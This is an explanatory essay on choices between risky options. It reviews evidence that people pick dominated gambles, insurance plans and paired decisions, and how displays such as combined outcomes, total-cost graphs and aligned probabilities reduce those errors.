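A defender of expected utility can accept these results and argue that people who choose C want more money but misjudge which lottery offers it. The evidence partly supports this argument, since most people who chose G− also judged it more likely to pay better.

Expected-utility theory would then describe what people want, and a separate theory of error would explain why they sometimes fail to choose it. Since random slips can't account for the choices, the theory of error would have to predict which descriptions mislead people, and in which direction. Predicting choices between merged gambles would then depend on the theory of error, because expected utility alone would get them wrong.

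If the defence is right, expected utility should at least describe choices better when the gambles are easier to compare. Glöckner, Renerte and Schmidt (2020), in *Violations of coalescing in parametric utility measurement*, tested this with 6,048 choices by 54 students at the University of Kiel. Half of the choices were between split gambles. They scored each theory on how badly it fitted the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters, so a lower score is better. Expected utility scored 3,870 for merged gambles and 3,816 for split ones.

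The students' decision weights were also closer to the probabilities when the gambles were split. In one standard formula, where 1 means no distortion, the estimate was 0.84 for merged gambles and 0.998 for split ones. Some of what looks like a taste for or against risk may therefore come from difficulty in comparing merged gambles.

This gives the defence some support but does not settle the question. Across all the split gambles, models with decision weights still fitted somewhat better than expected utility. Their advantage disappeared only in a subset of 16 closely comparable pairs, eight in each form. The experiment also included no losses and no certain outcomes, and departures from expected utility tend to be strongest when an outcome is certain.

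### Incentives, learning and markets

People might think harder if more money were at stake, which gives economists another reason to doubt that such errors matter outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman reply that incentives work by making people pay attention and deliberate for longer, which helps with carelessness but not with a faulty impression. For example, offering someone money won't help them see that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal unless they can also measure them.

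Tversky and Kahneman say that real payoffs "hardly reduced" violations of dominance, but in their paired decisions the rate was 13 percentage points lower with small real stakes. They later cited a study by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, who let students in Beijing earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average payoff. High stakes don't remove the overweighting of small probabilities, but those bets didn't test dominance.

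Tversky and Kahneman argue that experience may not correct people's mistakes, because learning requires prompt and accurate feedback. The results of important decisions often come late, depend partly on luck and don't reveal what the other option would have brought. In the marble lotteries, for example, D pays 20 cents more than C on average, but single draws range from a loss of $15 to a win of $45. Someone who learned only from the payoffs would need to play each lottery about 27,000 times before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

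Finally, competition might drive out people who choose badly, or let better-informed traders cancel their effect on prices. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this sometimes happens, but cite racetrack betting as a case where it doesn't. Bets on which horse will win are priced efficiently, but bettors underestimate the chance that a favourite will finish second or third. The error is large enough for someone betting against the crowd to profit, even though racegoers have money at stake, long experience and frequent feedback.

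## How should risky options be presented?

Presenters can help people avoid a worse option by showing the combined result of linked decisions, stating each option's total consequences, leaving out dominated options, and aligning the probabilities across options. All four methods have limits, and a display that reveals dominance can also change people's choices when there is no right answer.

### Combining linked decisions

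Tversky and Kahneman published a pair of decisions in 1981 in which most people made two choices that together left them $10 worse off than the opposite choices would have. This is an example of narrow bracketing, or making each of several decisions without considering their combined result. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in a London laboratory and in a survey of the US public, and added new problems of the same kind. Some participants saw two separate decisions, and others chose directly among the four possible combinations.

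| Share choosing the dominated pair | Decisions shown separately | Combinations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes | 34% | not tested |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes | 54% | not tested |
| Survey, original problem | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, problem with a sure $850 | 40% | 3% |
| Survey, problem with a $500 loss or $600 win | 50% | 29% |

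The stakes in the survey were all large and hypothetical. The 28% is much lower than the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found with small, real stakes, and barely above the 25% that random choice would produce. But random choice would also produce 25% when the combinations are shown, and none of the 45 people who saw them chose the dominated one.

Showing the combinations can also reveal a good option that is easy to miss. In one survey problem, people could take a sure gain of $850 in one decision and a sure loss of $650 in the other. About a third chose both when the decisions were separate, but 72% chose the same pair when it was shown as a sure gain of $200.

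The result in the table's last row is harder to explain. The dominated combination was an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing, and the better one was an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. The dominance is easy to see, yet 29% of people chose the worse combination. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the error rates for the other two combined displays were only 6% and 3%. Rabin and Weizsäcker wondered whether the $1,000 loss looked larger beside a small gain, but said they had no good explanation.

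A more practical limit is how quickly the number of combinations grows. Two decisions with two options each produce four combinations, but ten such decisions produce 1,024. Also, nobody can list the combinations for decisions a person doesn't yet know they will face.

### Why almost any narrow bracketer is vulnerable

The original problem relies on people being cautious about gains and willing to gamble on losses, but Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that neither is necessary. Their proof uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payoff minus the sure amount the person considers equally good.

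Suppose someone values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $40, so the risk premium is $10. They worry less about the same risk when they are sure of at least $1,000, so they value an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100 at $1,048. Now the premium is only $2. Offer this person two decisions:

1. A sure $41, or an even chance of $0 or $100. They take the $41.
2. A sure $1,047, or an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100. They take the gamble.

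Together, these choices give an even chance of $1,041 or $1,141. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of $1,047 or $1,147, which is $6 more in either case. The person was always risk-averse and never faced a loss, but still made a dominated pair of choices.

Such a pair exists for any narrow bracketer whose risk premium for some gamble changes when a fixed amount is added to all its outcomes. The only exceptions are narrow bracketers with constant absolute risk aversion, whose premium never changes in this way. Economists widely agree that this is not the best description of people's preferences.

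Even these people can choose a dominated combination if the gambles are not independent. Suppose someone values an even chance of $100 at $40 and faces two choices. The first is between $45 and a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and the second is between $45 and a bet that pays $100 if the same flip lands tails. Considering each choice alone, they take $45 twice and get $90, although the two bets together would have paid $100 whichever way the coin landed.

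The proof shows that these traps exist but not how often people meet them. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from the survey answers that someone with typical preferences could be led to give up about $183 in a single pair of decisions. People who answered three mathematics questions correctly chose dominated pairs slightly less often than others, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) studies people who sort their sources of income into groups and judge the risk of each group separately. It shows that dominance is easier to satisfy when the groups are broader. This suggests that combining some decisions can help even when combining all of them is impractical.

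### What the paired decisions reveal about bracketing

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of the survey decisions. That estimate assumes that everyone has the same preferences, apart from random variation in their choices. Ellis and Freeman (2020) point out in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that the paired decisions can show that someone is not considering the combined result, but not that they are bracketing narrowly. The decisions also can't show how people who avoid the dominated pair are bracketing. In the laboratory, for example, 40% of those playing for small real stakes took both gambles. They may have considered the combined result or simply liked each gamble.

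Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments in which people divided budgets while investing, sharing money or shopping for fictitious goods. The same budget appeared alone and alongside others, so the researchers could check whether a person's choices fitted a stable set of preferences applied to each budget separately (narrow bracketing) or to the total (broad bracketing). Narrow bracketing best described 73% of people and broad bracketing 14%. Most people seem to bracket narrowly, but the share who choose a dominated pair doesn't measure how many do.

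### Dominated health plans

Choosing health insurance also requires people to combine figures that appear separately. Buyers pay the premium whether or not they need care, and the deductible is how much of their medical bills they must pay before the insurer contributes. Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of a US firm and found that 61% chose a financially dominated plan, meaning that another plan the firm offered them would have cost less whatever their medical bills were.

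For example, an employee could pay $528 more in premiums to lower the deductible by $250. An employee with no medical bills would lose the full $528, and one with large bills would save at most $250, leaving them at least $278 worse off. The more expensive plan is statewise dominated, where each state is a possible amount of medical bills.

In follow-up experiments with hypothetical choices, a shorter and simpler menu helped little, but spelling out the financial consequences cut dominated choices from 48% to 18%. Bhargava and colleagues concluded that people chose dominated plans mainly because they understood insurance poorly. Whether dominance is transparent therefore depends on the reader as well as the description. Comparing these plans takes one subtraction, but a reader who doesn't know how a deductible works may see only that one plan has a lower premium and the other a lower deductible.

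### Stating total costs

Samek and Sydnor (2020), in *Impact of Consequence Information on Insurance Choice*, tested a graph that does the calculation for the reader. They asked 201 university students to choose insurance for a fictional young worker, and paid them according to how much money the worker had left. One menu had four plans:

| Plan | Premium | Deductible | Most the worker could pay in a year |
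|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | $817 | $1,000 | $4,317 |
| Blue | $1,321 | $750 | $4,571 |
| Red | $1,419 | $500 | $4,419 |
| Black | $1,957 | $250 | $4,707 |

The last column adds the premium to the plan's limit on other costs. Students who saw the usual table of features had to do this addition themselves. Only 39% of them chose Purple, the cheapest plan at every level of medical bills. Other students saw a graph of each plan's total cost at ten equally likely levels of medical spending. Purple's line was below the others throughout, and 93% of these students chose it.

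The graph helped most when people had trouble with the calculation. In the two larger menus with a dominant plan, students who failed both questions about calculating costs were about 20 percentage points less likely than others to choose the best plan when the plans were shown in a table, but this gap disappeared when they were shown in the graph.

Samek and Sydnor then surveyed 692 Americans about hypothetical plans, with spending figures based on each person's age, gender and health. Adding the graph to the table cut the share choosing a statewise dominated plan from 50% to 24%. Giving each plan's average total cost instead was only about half as effective. A lower average doesn't show that a plan is cheaper in every case, so a buyer may still think the other plan offers useful protection.

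Unfortunately, the graph also made people less likely to choose a lower-deductible plan when that plan gave much better protection. One such plan cost $300 more in premiums but reduced the most the buyer could pay in a year by $1,250. Most people chose the better-protected plans with either display, but Samek and Sydnor think the graph may have led some people simply to choose the lowest premium.

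### When people know which plan is cheaper

Even a clear display may not change what people do. Sydnor and Park (2025, *Report on Health Plan Choice Study*) ran a randomised trial with 2,718 employees of the Universities of Wisconsin. For a single person, one plan had a $250 deductible and cost $115 a month. The other had a $1,600 deductible and cost $42 a month, and the employer also put $750 a year into a health savings account for medical costs. The high-deductible plan saved $876 a year in premiums, so with the employer's contribution it was $1,626 better before medical bills. Past claims suggested that it would be cheaper over the year for nearly everyone.

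All the employees saw the usual descriptions of the plans. One group also watched a video about the trade-offs, and another watched the video and saw graphs of the likely costs for people with similar health needs.

| | Usual information | Video | Video and graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the high-deductible plan would probably cost them less | 41% | 50% | 63% |
| Intended to choose it | 41% | 42% | 47% |
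| Enrolled in it | 41% | 43% | 43% |

The graphs increased the share who recognised the cheaper plan by 22 percentage points, but enrolment rose by only two points, an increase that could be due to chance. Some employees wrote that they preferred what they were used to, and others did not want to manage a savings account. The volunteers were also more likely to have the high-deductible plan already (36%, compared with 19% of people in the state's insurance programme), which may have left fewer people open to switching.

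Some employees had a good reason to stay with the more expensive plan. The high-deductible plan saves money month by month, but a large medical bill can come in January, so the plan that costs less over the year can be worse for someone with nothing set aside. Among employees who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency, 32% of those with the usual information intended to choose the high-deductible plan, compared with 25% of those who saw the video and 29% of those who also saw the graphs.

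Samek and Sydnor's students didn't have this problem, because their pay depended only on the fictional worker's money at the end of the year. A display for real buyers should show both the total and when they might have to pay. Sydnor and Park also suggest explaining the plans to new employees, who are not yet used to either one.

### Leaving out dominated options

An employer could remove a dominated plan instead of explaining it. Liu and Sydnor (2020), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, found that many employers could have done so, using survey data on US firms that offered one lower-deductible plan alongside a high-deductible plan with a health account. At 62% of these firms, the most an employee could pay in a year was lower with the high-deductible plan. At a third, that plan cost less whatever the employee's medical bills were. At about half, a risk-averse employee who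 cared only about total yearly cost should have preferred it. These estimates assume that the high-deductible plan gave access to doctors and hospitals at least as good as those in the other plan.

Most employees were in the lower-deductible plan, even at firms where the higher-deductible plan dominated. Removing the worse plan would protect people who don't understand insurance, without requiring them to read anything. But it would take away a useful choice from people who could not pay a large bill early in the year.

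Removing the plan could also raise the price of the one that remains. Healthier employees tend to choose high deductibles, which makes those plans cheaper to run, and Liu and Sydnor find evidence that firms pass this difference on in their premiums. If everyone had to join the high-deductible plan, it would cover the less healthy employees too, and its premium would probably rise. People already in the plan would then be paying for some of the savings of those who switched.

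Better displays could further raise the premium of the lower-deductible plan if they lead more of the less healthy people to choose it. In Samek and Sydnor's survey, people who expected higher medical costs were less likely to choose a high deductible. The graph appeared to strengthen this tendency, although the estimate was imprecise.

### Lining up probabilities

For a single choice between two gambles, lining up the outcomes and probabilities in a table works very well. In Leland and colleagues' experiment, almost nobody chose the dominated gamble when the table lined them up. Having the presenter do this is better than teaching people to do it themselves, since training had little effect.

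The method requires known probabilities, and a gamble with many possible outcomes may need too many columns. Samek and Sydnor's graph avoids a long table by dividing medical spending into ten equally likely groups. Each point on one plan's line then has the same probability as the point above or below it on another plan's line. The graph loses some detail because each point is an average for its group.

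Lining up the probabilities also makes people less willing to take risks in some choices where neither gamble dominates. A presenter who uses this format to prevent errors may therefore also influence choices that were not errors. For those choices, the presenter can't decide which display to use by asking which one produces fewer mistakes.

The lung-cancer problem shows the same difficulty with wording. People chose radiation more often when they read death rates than when they read survival rates. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that radiation's immediate advantage seems larger when described as a fall in the risk of death from 10% to 0% than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. But neither treatment dominates the other, because radiation is safer at first and surgery is better after five years.

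If a doctor graphed the survival rates for both treatments, the lines would cross. Unlike Purple in the insurance menu, neither treatment is better at every point, and a clearer display couldn't change that. The doctor can give both survival and death rates so that the patient doesn't see only one description, but the choice still depends on how much the patient values a safer first year compared with a better chance of living five years.
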